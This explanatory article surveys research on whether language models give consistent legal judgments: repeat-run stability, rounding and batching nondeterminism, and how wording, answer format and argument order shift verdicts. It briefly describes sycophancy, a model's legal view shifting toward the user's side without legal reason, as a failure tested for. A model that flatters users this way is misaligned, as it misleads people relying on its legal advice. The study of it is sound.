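# Consistency, prompt sensitivity and hidden bias in language models' legal judgments

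## What would it mean for a model's legal judgments to be consistent?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in response to text. People now ask them legal questions, such as who should win a dispute, whether a contract clause is enforceable, or whether a planned act is lawful. Research on consistency examines whether a model reaches the same conclusion when everything legally relevant stays the same, and whether its conclusion changes when something relevant does. In this research, prompt sensitivity means that an answer depends on how the user words or arranges the question. Hidden bias means that an answer depends on something like a party's name, but the model's written reasons show no sign of it. A person who asks only once cannot tell what other answers the model might have given.

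### One dispute in six versions

In an invented dispute, Harlow Bakery orders an oven from Denton Ovens for delivery on March 1 and pays a $20,000 deposit. Their contract lets the bakery cancel and recover the deposit if the oven arrives more than ten days late. The oven arrives on March 15, fourteen days late, and the bakery cancels that afternoon. Denton refuses to return the money, arguing that the delay did no harm because the bakery had already postponed its opening until April. The governing law enforces the plain words of such a clause and requires no proof of loss, so the bakery should win.

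A researcher can now give a model the same dispute in six versions.

| Version | What differs from the original | Should the conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeated | Nothing | No |
| 2. Reworded | "Two weeks late" replaces "fourteen days late" | No |
| 3. Reordered | Denton's argument comes before the bakery's | No |
| 4. New identities | The bakery's owner is Aisha Rahman instead of Emily Clark | No |
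| 5. User takes a side | The user adds, "I work for Denton" | No |
| 6. New material fact | The oven arrives on March 8, seven days late | Yes, Denton should win |

Versions 2 to 5 each contain a legally irrelevant change, which is an edit that gives no reason under the governing law for a different outcome. A model that finds for the bakery in all of them shows invariance. If it then finds for Denton in version 6, it also shows legal sensitivity. A flip is any change in the final conclusion between two runs or two versions, and only the change in the last row of the table should cause one. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides its test edits into changes that should alter a model's decision and changes that should not.

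A small slip in writing these edits can turn an irrelevant change into a material one. Replacing "more than ten days" with "ten days or more" matters if the oven comes exactly ten days late. If the new owner in version 4 were a private person buying for a home kitchen, consumer-protection law might apply. A rewording can also change the expected answer from yes to no without changing the expected result, as when "Should the bakery get its deposit back?" becomes "May Denton keep the deposit?"

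The reply to version 5 can reasonably differ in some ways, because a user who works for Denton may want advice on settling or the best argument for Denton's side. But the model's view of who ought to win should not change. Researchers call it sycophancy when that view shifts toward the user's side without a legal reason.

### How a prompt becomes a conclusion

The prompt consists of the user's text and any instructions from the company that runs the service. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Sampling software then picks one token and adds it to the text. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. This process produces the name of the winning party in the same way as every other word.

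Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the next token would be "Harlow" with a probability of 70% and "Denton" with 30%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which raises "Harlow" to about 84%. Raising the temperature to 2 instead takes the square roots of the original probabilities before rescaling, which lowers "Harlow" to about 60%. At 0 the software always chooses the most likely token.

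A temperature of 0 should therefore give the same text every time, but on commercial services it usually does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the cause to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. The probabilities computed for one user's request can therefore shift slightly with how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny shift can change which one the model picks, and all later text builds on that choice. In the essay's test, 1,000 runs of one request at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, identical up to the 103rd token.

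Special software that fixes the order of the additions made all 1,000 texts the same. For a legal question, that would ensure identical answers only for version 1 of the oven dispute. A reworded prompt is a new input with new probabilities, so a model that returns the same text every time for each wording can still favor the bakery under one wording and Denton under another.

Users of many newer models cannot set the temperature. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, had to run OpenAI's GPT-5 at its fixed temperature of 1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which covers the company's top models of November 2026, instructs users to omit the setting. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the parameters that can produce an error on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Users of these models therefore cannot follow the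 advice to "turn the temperature down", which was common in work from 2024 and 2025.

A stray word early in the analysis probably should not change who wins the original oven dispute, since fourteen is more than ten however the analysis begins. But it could change the winner if the contract had let the bakery cancel when delivery was "unreasonably late". One analysis might start from the postponed opening, reason that the two-week delay caused the bakery no loss, and find the delay reasonable. Another might start from the fixed date and the size of the deposit, and find that a buyer on those terms need not wait two weeks. Each sentence becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so an early emphasis tends to carry through to the end. This can also happen in the long working notes that many current models write, out of the user's sight, before the visible answer.

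In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) had a legal expert compare pairs of answers from late-2024 models. In each pair, the same model had answered the same question twice and picked opposite winners. The expert found no unsound analysis in any pair, only differences in how the answers weighed the arguments or interests. In one question, about limits on commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the runs disagreed on that point. A lawyer who read only one answer from a pair would have had little reason to distrust it.

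A statement of confidence might not have helped either. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme use "confidence" to mean how certain a model is that a single answer is correct, whereas stability is how much its answers vary over many runs. A model's output can express certainty in the bakery's case on Monday and equal certainty in Denton's on Tuesday.

### Rules, standards and hard cases

The two wordings of the cancellation clause illustrate an old distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. A rule attaches a fixed result to stated facts. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, where a driver who goes faster has broken the law whatever the circumstances. A standard uses evaluative terms, such as "reasonable care", that take judgment to apply. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing.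 Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. Under the rule, Denton could have counted to ten in advance, but under the standard it could only have guessed what a court would later call unreasonable.

Posner and Saran use a pair of this kind from American law. Two people from one state have a car accident in another, and a court in a third state must choose which state's law governs the damages. A Wyoming court applies the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, so it must consider where the injury and the careless conduct took place, where the parties live and where their relationship is centered.

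The choice between a rule and a standard also determines which facts are relevant. Under the ten-day clause, a tester could add or delete the bakery's postponed opening without changing the correct result, but under the "unreasonably late" clause it may be the most important fact. Testers therefore have to settle what the law is before they can label an edit irrelevant.

Standards produce many of the hard cases, disputes on which competent lawyers or judges disagree after considering the same materials. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected theirs from decisions of United States federal appeals courts in which one judge dissented. Judges may split because a case has a right answer that is difficult to find and some of them missed it, or because the law leaves the matter open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* mentions the person who innocently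 buys stolen goods. Some legal systems let the buyer keep them and others return them to the original owner, and both innocent parties arguably have equal claims. If a model flips between runs on a case that has a right answer, at least one run is wrong. Both conclusions may be acceptable when the law is open, so the objection to the flip then has to rest on something other than a wrong answer.

### Treating like cases alike

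The idea of consistency comes from the maxim, usually credited to Aristotle, that like cases should be treated alike. Suppose two bakeries have identical facts and identical contracts containing the phrase "unreasonably late", and they put the same question to the same model on the same day. One is told that it should win and the other that it should lose. Each answer might be defensible alone, but nothing in the law or the facts explains the difference.

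The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that if the first case was decided wrongly, equality is no reason to repeat the mistake. The maxim matters most where the law allowed more than one outcome and the first judge chose one. Under precedent, once a court has settled such a question, later courts generally follow its ruling or point to a difference that justifies departing from it. A language model normally starts each conversation with no record of its earlier conclusions, so it decides the question anew each time someone asks.

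The maxim also does not identify which cases are alike. The legal scholar Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, calls it almost empty without some criterion of likeness, because any two things are alike in some respects and different in others. In his view, judges who follow a precedent ascribe likeness to two cases rather than discover it. In a famous example, which the encyclopedia entry also uses, a manufacturer was held liable to a woman who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it. Whether a later case about a defective tool is "the same" depends on whether the first one concerned drinks, things people consume, or any article that can injure someone if carelessly made.

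Test designers face the same choice when they sort edits into relevant and irrelevant ones, and their sorting is open to dispute. Chen and colleagues, who work with criminal cases, treat intent, the severity of harm and self-defense as material, and the defendant's gender and wealth, the order of the narration and attributes of the victim as irrelevant. Most of this is uncontroversial, but a victim's age is part of the definition of some crimes. Posner and Saran raise a similar doubt about the accident case, which they took from an earlier experiment on federal judges. The designers of that experiment treated the law of the parties' shared home state as the only correct answer under the South Dakota standard. Posner and Saran think the legal materials also permit applying the law of the place of the accident. If so, some answers scored as errors in such a test are exercises of the discretion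 that the standard grants.

### Five properties that can come apart

"Consistent" can therefore refer to several different things, and a model may have one without the others.

| Property | What the tester compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Repeated runs of the identical question | The bakery wins 14 runs of 20, a stability of 70% |
| Invariance | The original and a version with a legally irrelevant change | The bakery loses once Denton's argument comes first |
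| Legal sensitivity | The original and a version with a material change | The bakery still wins when the oven is seven days late |
| Bias | Many pairs of cases that differ in one irrelevant feature | Owners with one kind of name win more often |
| Accuracy | The model's conclusions and an answer key | Denton wins on the original facts |

*LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of fairness in models that act as judges, likewise separately scores inconsistency, bias, and errors that affect some groups more than others.

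A model that always finds for the defendant shows why one score is not enough. It is perfectly stable, because no rewording or change of name changes its answer. It also gets version 6 of the oven dispute right, because Denton happens to be the defendant. If defendants win 60 of the 100 cases in a test, the model scores 60% for accuracy. But its legal sensitivity is zero, so nobody could learn anything about a dispute by asking it.

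Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model gets the same cases wrong every time. Suppose one model gets the same 80 of 100 cases right in every run, while another has an 80% chance of getting each case right. Both have an average accuracy of 80%. A careful reviewer can find the 20 cases the first model gets wrong and look for what they have in common. With the second, every litigant faces a one-in-five chance of the wrong result for reasons unrelated to the case. That is close to deciding by coin toss, which the law forbids judges to do. Accuracy figures are even less reliable in hard cases, since the answer key is often the ruling of a divided court. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted the majority's winner as correct, although one judge in each case had heard the same arguments and disagreed.

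Bias is easy to confuse with noise, the unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. If the bakery wins 80% of runs whether its owner is named Emily Clark or Aisha Rahman, the name has no effect on its chances. A tester who ran each version once would still see the two conclusions differ 32% of the time. This is the repeat baseline, the rate at which answers differ when the prompt stays the same. If the bakery's chances fell to 60% under the second name, the two versions would differ in 44% of comparisons, and only the extra 12 points would be due to the name.

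## Does a model give the same answer when asked the same legal question again?

A model often gives a different answer, and how often depends mostly on the kind of question. Models nearly always repeat their answer to a multiple-choice question about legal knowledge. But when two leading models from late 2024 were given the same prompts repeatedly about disputes that had divided a court, one changed its choice of winner on 43% of the questions and the other on 50%. Models from 2026 are largely consistent on simpler contract questions, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on hard disputes with them.

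### Five hundred disputes that divided judges

The figures for hard disputes come from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who used 500 decisions in which a panel of federal appeals judges had split. They excluded very short opinions, which tend to concern simple procedural points, very long ones, which are hard to summarize, and lawsuits based on state law, which varies from state to state. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case to about 665 words, with three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They told it to change the names, so that other models would not recognize a case from their training data, and to make both sides' arguments equally strong without hinting at who had won.

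The researchers sent each question 20 times, in identical words, to each of three models. They set the temperature to 0 and adjusted the other available settings to minimize randomness. Each model first wrote a legal analysis, and the researchers then asked it in a second message which party should prevail. A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner.

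| Model | Unstable questions (of 500) | Share unstable | Answers that matched the court's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The share of unstable questions is higher than the chance that a second answer will contradict the first, because a question counts as unstable whether its answers split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a stability just under 100%. At 19 to 1, two people who each asked once would get opposite answers about 10% of the time.

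Answers to other questions split much more evenly. One question concerned a Colorado law that closed certain criminal records to anyone who wanted them for direct advertising. Two law partners and the director of a recovery program had used the records to write to people facing traffic and alcohol charges, and they argued that the law violated their right to free speech. As described earlier, a model could write a sound analysis for either side of this commercial-speech question. GPT-4o's answers split 12 to 8, Claude 3.5's split 11 to 9, and Gemini 1.5's split 10 to 10. Two lawyers who each asked the same model once would have had a roughly even chance of getting opposite advice.

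Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, chosen to cover the whole range of GPT-4o's stability. o1 was an early reasoning model, which wrote long working notes before answering, and it ran only at a temperature of 1. It was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions (28%, with a margin of error of 12 points). If o1 were as unstable as GPT-4o, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. o1 was therefore probably more stable than GPT-4o, even though it ran with deliberate randomness in every word and GPT-4o ran with almost none. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning may make outcomes more consistent, but they could not test this because OpenAI keeps o1's workings private.

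The models matched the courts about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme treat the small departures from 50% as statistically significant, with a margin of error of about one point. That margin assumes 10,000 independent answers per model, but each model answered the same 500 questions 20 times. Counting each question once would widen the margin to more than four points, making all three results compatible with guessing. The models agreed with one another more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. Similar training may explain this, or o1's summaries may have favored one side in some questions despite the instruction to keep them balanced.

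### A thousand runs of each task

A later study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on a wider range of legal work. The person who ran it describes the results in *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025). Each task ran 1,000 times under settings meant to keep the output as consistent as possible. Knowledge tasks were multiple-choice questions like those on a bar exam. Analysis tasks required applying legal principles to new facts, and research tasks required finding and citing authorities. The simple versions had fewer and shorter subtasks than the complex ones.

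| Task | Consistency, simple version | Consistency, complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Research | 21–75% | Below 26% |

Each range runs from the least to the most consistent of the four models. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on complex tasks overall, at 57%.

These percentages look much worse than those for the appeals cases, but they measure consistency more strictly. The scoring ignored differences in wording, but two answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome agreed. Suppose two runs on the oven dispute both find for Harlow Bakery, one because the clause is plain and the other because Denton accepted the risk of delay. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme would count them as the same answer, while the 1,000-run study would count them as different. A score of 17% therefore doesn't mean that the model picked a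 different winner in most runs. The study also ran each task 1,000 times, so its 12,000 tests cover few tasks. Its figures are precise for those tasks but may not apply to others.

The low scores for research are less surprising given that a request for authorities may have dozens of acceptable answers, any of which a run can add or drop, while a question about who should win has only two possible answers. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) found something similar in a task with less room for choice. A model read 50 court judgments and listed the legal issues in each, along with the sources cited on each issue. The researchers then repeated the task with the same prompts, model version and settings, including a temperature of 0. The two lists of issues overlapped by 78.3%, where 100% means identical lists. For the issues that matched, the cited sources overlapped by 73.2%. The cited sources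 differed as much between the two runs as between the model and human annotators, so part of the apparent disagreement between the model and the annotators was due to the model's inconsistency between runs.

Models repeat their exact wording even less often. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), which uses questions about Mexican regulation, a model at temperature 0 reproduced its earlier text exactly for only 5% to 30% of the questions. Most lawyers wouldn't mind if the advice stayed the same, but a firm that has to document how it reached a conclusion might.

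### What newer models do with contracts and written rules

The best evidence from 2026 concerns the reading of contracts. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether confidentiality agreements supported, contradicted or did not mention each of 17 fixed statements, such as a statement that the recipient may copy confidential information. In one part of the study, they put all 17 statements about 30 contracts to ten models, then repeated the requests unchanged. The table shows how many of each model's 510 judgments changed the second time.

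| Model | Judgments changed (of 510) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B and 9B (each) | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0.8% |
| Jev 1.13 | 4 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 | 6.5% |

Jev is a decision model, which picks among fixed options instead of writing text. The two Qwen models are small enough to run on one chip, and the researchers ran them on their own machines at temperature 0 with the working notes switched off. On another set of contracts, they switched the notes on and changed the sampling settings, and roughly one in ten pairs of identical requests produced different judgments. Either change could be responsible, but the perfect score clearly depended on the setup, not just the models.

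These shares aren't directly comparable with the 10.6% to 50.4% from the appeals cases, so they don't show that the problem has nearly gone away. The question of whether a contract mentions copying usually has a clear answer, whereas every appeals case had divided the judges. The counting also differs. If a judgment has a 5% chance of coming out the other way, a difference will appear about 10% of the time with one repeat, but 64% of the time with 20 runs.

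Zhang and colleagues also sent four of the models the same request twelve times for each of 30 contract statements. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on every statement, Claude Sonnet 5 and Jev did so on 29, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so on only 24. Even models from the same year can therefore differ greatly in how consistently they answer identical requests.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) found a similar spread in a task outside the law. Six models applied written rules to customer-support conversations, and each model received every request three times. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Five of the six models scored at least 0.85, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 0.97, and the sixth, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 0.74.

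### How identical prompts produce different texts

In early 2025 Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only list possible reasons for their results, because the companies don't disclose how they run their models. Later that year, engineers working with models they could inspect traced the process in detail, which begins with the rounding described in the previous section.

Suppose a machine keeps only three digits of any number and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real models keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time, many times for every token.

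The order of the additions changes because the software divides the work to keep the whole chip busy. Most large models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work in parallel. When the server is handling a large batch of requests, each core can compute complete sums by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine their partial results. This is faster, but it groups the numbers differently. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting small discrepancies spread from layer to layer inside the model, and from each token to the next, until they can alter the text.

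In the usual software for running models, the same set of requests gives the same numbers every time, and only the load on the server is unpredictable. Thinking Machines therefore also rejected the popular explanation that results are random because the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) also notes that such discrepancies matter when the top two tokens are almost equally likely. In the Thinking Machines test described earlier, the prompt asked about Richard Feynman, and the first near-tie came after his date of birth. The model continued with "Queens, New York" in 992 of the 1,000 runs and with "New York City" in the other eight, both of which are true. More near-ties followed, and the most common of the 80 different texts appeared only 78 times.

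A long legal analysis leaves room for many such near-ties. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In reasoning models, the top two tokens were often almost equally probable, and a rounding difference near the start could grow into a different chain of reasoning. The accuracy of these models also varied more between setups than that of models without long working notes. Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with the finding that o1 was steadier than GPT-4o, because a longer analysis gives two runs more chances to diverge but also more chances to return to the same conclusion. It is unknown which effect is stronger on hard legal questions.

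The number format also matters. Most services store each number in 16 bits to save memory and time. In the 2025 study, switching to 32 bits almost eliminated the variation. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) switched from one 16-bit format to another on the same hardware and changed nothing else. Between 49% and 100% of prompts then produced different text, depending on the model and the test. Their models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

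Engineers can remove much of this variation if they accept slower service. Batch-invariant software, the remedy described earlier, fixes the order of the additions. In a Thinking Machines speed test, a small model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved batch-invariant version. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced the same approach for SGLang, a widely available program for running models. Du and Khan tried a fix that needs less computation. It redoes only the last step of the calculation in 32 bits, and only when the top tokens have nearly equal scores. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points and added about 4% to the running time, but the benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more.

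Even with batch-invariant software, a model's answers may depend on how many GPUs it runs on. Operators spread the largest models over several GPUs, and each GPU computes part of a sum. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that changing the number of GPUs also changes the order of addition, which a fixed grouping within each batch does not prevent. A company that moves a model to a different set of machines could therefore change some of its answers without changing the model itself.

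All of this applies at a temperature of 0. Where users can't lower the temperature, as with several models from 2026, the software also draws tokens at random and can pick one much less probable than the top one. Rounding then probably contributes little to the differences between answers. Some services let users fix the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws, but rounding differences can still change the probabilities used in those draws.

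### Answers that change over months

Repeating a question within a day doesn't show whether a model will give the same answer months later. Carissa Chen, an economics and law student, studied this using questions like those judges ask about the ordinary meaning of words in a statute. She drew on the writing of Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who had consulted ChatGPT while considering whether "landscaping" includes an in-ground trampoline. According to Harvard Law School, which reported on a panel about her paper in 2025, Chen put 100 such questions to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries, or about 500 for each question and model, spread over several experiments.

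Chen concluded that the same commercial model may answer the same question differently after a few months. Her example was whether a tomato is a vegetable, a question she would expect a person to answer the same way half a year later. The report gives no rate for such changes.

Answers can drift because companies update models without changing their names. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 got 89.7% of one set right in March 2026 and 98.5% in April, under the same model name. Several other results failed to repeat after six weeks, although the prompts and testing software were the same. The paper promotes its own rule engine as the stable alternative, which creates an incentive to stress the problem. Two scores from different dates also can't show whether the difference came from a change to the model or from ordinary variation.

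Answers can change between dates even when the model's version is supposed to be the same. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had a dated version of GPT-4o decide an appeal in a war-crimes case, using four versions of the case with 25 seeds each at a temperature of 0.7. When they later repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds, 24 gave the opposite decision, upholding the conviction on one date and reversing it on the other. The overall pattern hardly changed, and GPT-4o still followed precedent to about the same degree, so comparing only the averages would have missed the changes in individual decisions.

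### Technical noise or a close question?

Rounding, random draws and updates explain why two runs begin to differ. Whether the difference changes the verdict depends on how evenly the model's analysis is balanced between the outcomes, as the war-crimes appeal suggests. In half of the runs, the materials included a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and in the first round GPT-4o upheld it in 49 of those 50. Its treatment of precedent did not change significantly in the second round, so most of the 24 changed decisions were probably among the other 50 runs, where the precedent pointed toward acquittal and the model was more divided. Nearly half of those runs would then have changed, about as many as expected if the seed had no effect and the model made each decision independently, with roughly even odds.

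*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measures this more directly, although it studies grading rather than law. Jev reports a probability with each verdict, so the researchers could see how close each decision was. They graded the same chemistry answers five times in one day and confirmed that the same version of the model handled every request, which rules out a model update as the cause of any changes. In the two setups with published rates, about 3% of the items changed verdict at least once. Every item that changed had an average probability between 40% and 60%.

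Answers about clear legal material seem to be steady for the same reason. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes a system that scores texts for compliance with Canadian and Quebec law, from 0 for a violation to 1 for full compliance. Over five repeats, a compliant text scored between 0.88 and 0.95, while two texts with violations never scored above 0.05. Any sensible cutoff would have given each text the same result every time. But the test used only three texts, all of them clear-cut, so it shows little about borderline ones. The 1,000-run study can't show how steady answers are in borderline cases either, because its complex tasks had more and longer parts, which doesn't necessarily make the legal answer less clear.

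A model can give unstable answers to a question that lawyers would not consider close. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found only a weak tendency for different models to be unstable on the same questions. Correlations between pairs of models' stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance. Most of the instability was therefore specific to each model, which suggests that legal difficulty was not its main cause.

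This evidence is limited, though, because every question in the set came from a divided court, and the questions may have differed too little in difficulty for a strong shared pattern to appear. A sample that mixed routine disputes with divided ones might well show the models giving inconsistent answers on the same cases. Until someone runs that comparison, a lawyer who sees one model change its answer knows that the question is close for that model, but has only slight evidence that judges would disagree about it.

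Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a question is easy. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times for each of the 30 contract statements, but it was wrong on five of them. Chen suggested that when many models give the same answer under many conditions, as they do when asked whether a car is a vehicle, the answer may reflect a meaning that people share. That is a stricter test than asking one model repeatedly.

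Batch-invariant software would not settle a close case either. At a temperature of 0, it would presumably have made Gemini 1.5 name the same winner in the Colorado dispute all 20 times. Everyone who asked in those exact words would have received the same advice, which has some value if like cases should be treated alike. But the choice between Colorado and the advertisers might still have depended on a near-tie between two tokens, and users would no longer have seen the 10-to-10 split as a warning.

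## Do wording, answer format and the order of arguments change the answer?

Wording, answer format and the order of arguments can all change a model's answer, most easily when the dispute is close. Models from 2023 and 2024 that had to reply with a single word often contradicted themselves when researchers rephrased a positive question as a negative one. GPT-5 was fairly consistent when it reasoned before answering, but rewording a rule still changes the verdicts of some models from 2026. The clearest measurements of order effects come from models that grade other models' work, so it is uncertain how far they apply to lawsuits.

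### One insurance claim in nine formats

American judges often give a legal text the meaning that ordinary English speakers would give it. Judge Newsom was looking for this ordinary meaning when he asked about landscaping and trampolines. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether the form of such a question affects a language model's answer, using 138 short insurance disputes based on real policies. They published a longer analysis of the same experiment in *Prompting from the bench* (2026).

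In one dispute, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and to accessories in or on it. An accident damages his GPS device, and the question is whether he is covered, given how ordinary speakers understand "accessory". The researchers put each dispute in nine formats to 15 models, ranging from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. They compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", at the start of the reply, so the models could not write an analysis first. They set the temperature to 0, so random variation between runs probably explains little of the difference between formats.

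Two of the formats show how a model can contradict itself.

| Question about Steve | Model's answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that he is covered? | Yes | Covered |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | Yes | Not covered |

Llama 3.3, which had extra training in following instructions, gave this contradictory pair of answers for at least 46% of the disputes. Its share of "covered" conclusions fell by 46 percentage points when the statement contained "not", so its conclusion must have changed for at least that share of disputes.

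Each model reached the same conclusion about a given dispute in most of the nine formats. The next table shows how often each format led to the other conclusion, across all 15 models.

| Format (shortened) | Answer that means "covered" | Share of minority conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is he not covered? | No | 24% |
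| A. Covered, B. Not covered | A | 39% |
| A. Not covered, B. Covered | B | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | No | 61% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | Yes | 44% |

Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same conclusion in all nine formats. This is a strict standard, because one differing conclusion is enough to fail it. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion in at least seven formats for 125 of the 138 disputes. After the researchers dropped the four formats that most often produced a minority conclusion, GPT-4 reached the same conclusion in all five remaining formats for 92 disputes, or two-thirds.

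In at least 15% of the combinations, the conclusion depended on which of two options came first, and a lawyer might well list two options when asking a model a question. Few lawyers would ask a model whether it disagrees that Steve is not covered, a format that people also find hard.

Some models' answers barely depended on the dispute. Asked the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 gave the same answer for at least 127 of the 138 disputes. Two small Llama models always answered "yes" and another always answered "no". Their consistency on that format is worthless, like that of the model described earlier that always finds for the defendant.

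### Do the answers match what people think?

More than 1,300 people in the United States had already judged the same disputes, about 30 for each. Purushothama and colleagues measured how well the models matched these judgments using R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's probabilities account for. GPT-4 scored 0.60 on the plain yes-or-no question, the best result of any model and format, but only 0.07 on its worst format. A model can therefore match public opinion reasonably well under one wording and barely at all under another.

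GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, using a cutoff based on the human answers. Always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61%. In one dispute that GPT-4 got wrong, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people favored it.

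Scholars disagree about whether 83% is good enough. Eric Martínez, whose work Purushothama and colleagues discuss, found that GPT-4 matched the lay majority on 78% of questions from decided American cases. He concluded that models can track the public's understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should not rely on a tool that is wrong about one time in six. Their figures are similar, but they disagree about whether to compare a model with a perfect survey or with a judge's own intuition.

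Other studies found closer matches between models and people. Kruse (2026) used GPT-4o to imitate the 2,835 participants in a survey about what counts as a "vehicle", and the distribution of answers did not differ significantly from the real one. But that test covers a single word, and Kruse's proposed tool would give every user the same prompt, which doesn't show that a different wording would give the same result. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tracked people's fairly well but varied less. One statistical test found differences on 19 questions, only four of them extreme.

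### Two thousand paraphrases of each dispute

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested more natural variations in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). Choi took five contract disputes from an article that had recommended using models to help interpret contracts, and had Claude 3.5 rewrite each one 2,000 times, including the question and the term at issue. The models under test then chose between two readings without reasoning first, and Choi measured how the readings' relative probability changed across the rewrites.

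For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the share of paraphrases that changed the verdict differed sharply between the five disputes. It was at most 1.8% in one dispute, at most 3.0% in another, 2–9% in a third, and 28–52% and 31–47% in the remaining two.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026) derived these figures in *Generative Gap Filling* from Choi's statistics on how widely the probabilities spread. They also wrote the article that Choi was criticizing, which gives them an interest in a mild reading of Choi's results. They point out that all five disputes are among the most contested that reach appeals courts, and that Choi's two measures of the model's leaning disagree. For one dispute, token probabilities imply that at least 28% of paraphrases changed the verdict, while the confidence measure implies at most 3.5%. The size of the wording effect thus depends partly on how a researcher extracts the answer.

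Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which a user tries different wordings until the model gives the desired conclusion. This is more likely to succeed in some disputes than in others. If 28% of paraphrases produce an answer that favors a lawyer's client, a lawyer who tries five at random has about an 81% chance of getting at least one favorable answer. If only 1.8% do, the chance is about 9%. An opponent who sees only the successful prompt cannot tell how many others the lawyer tried.

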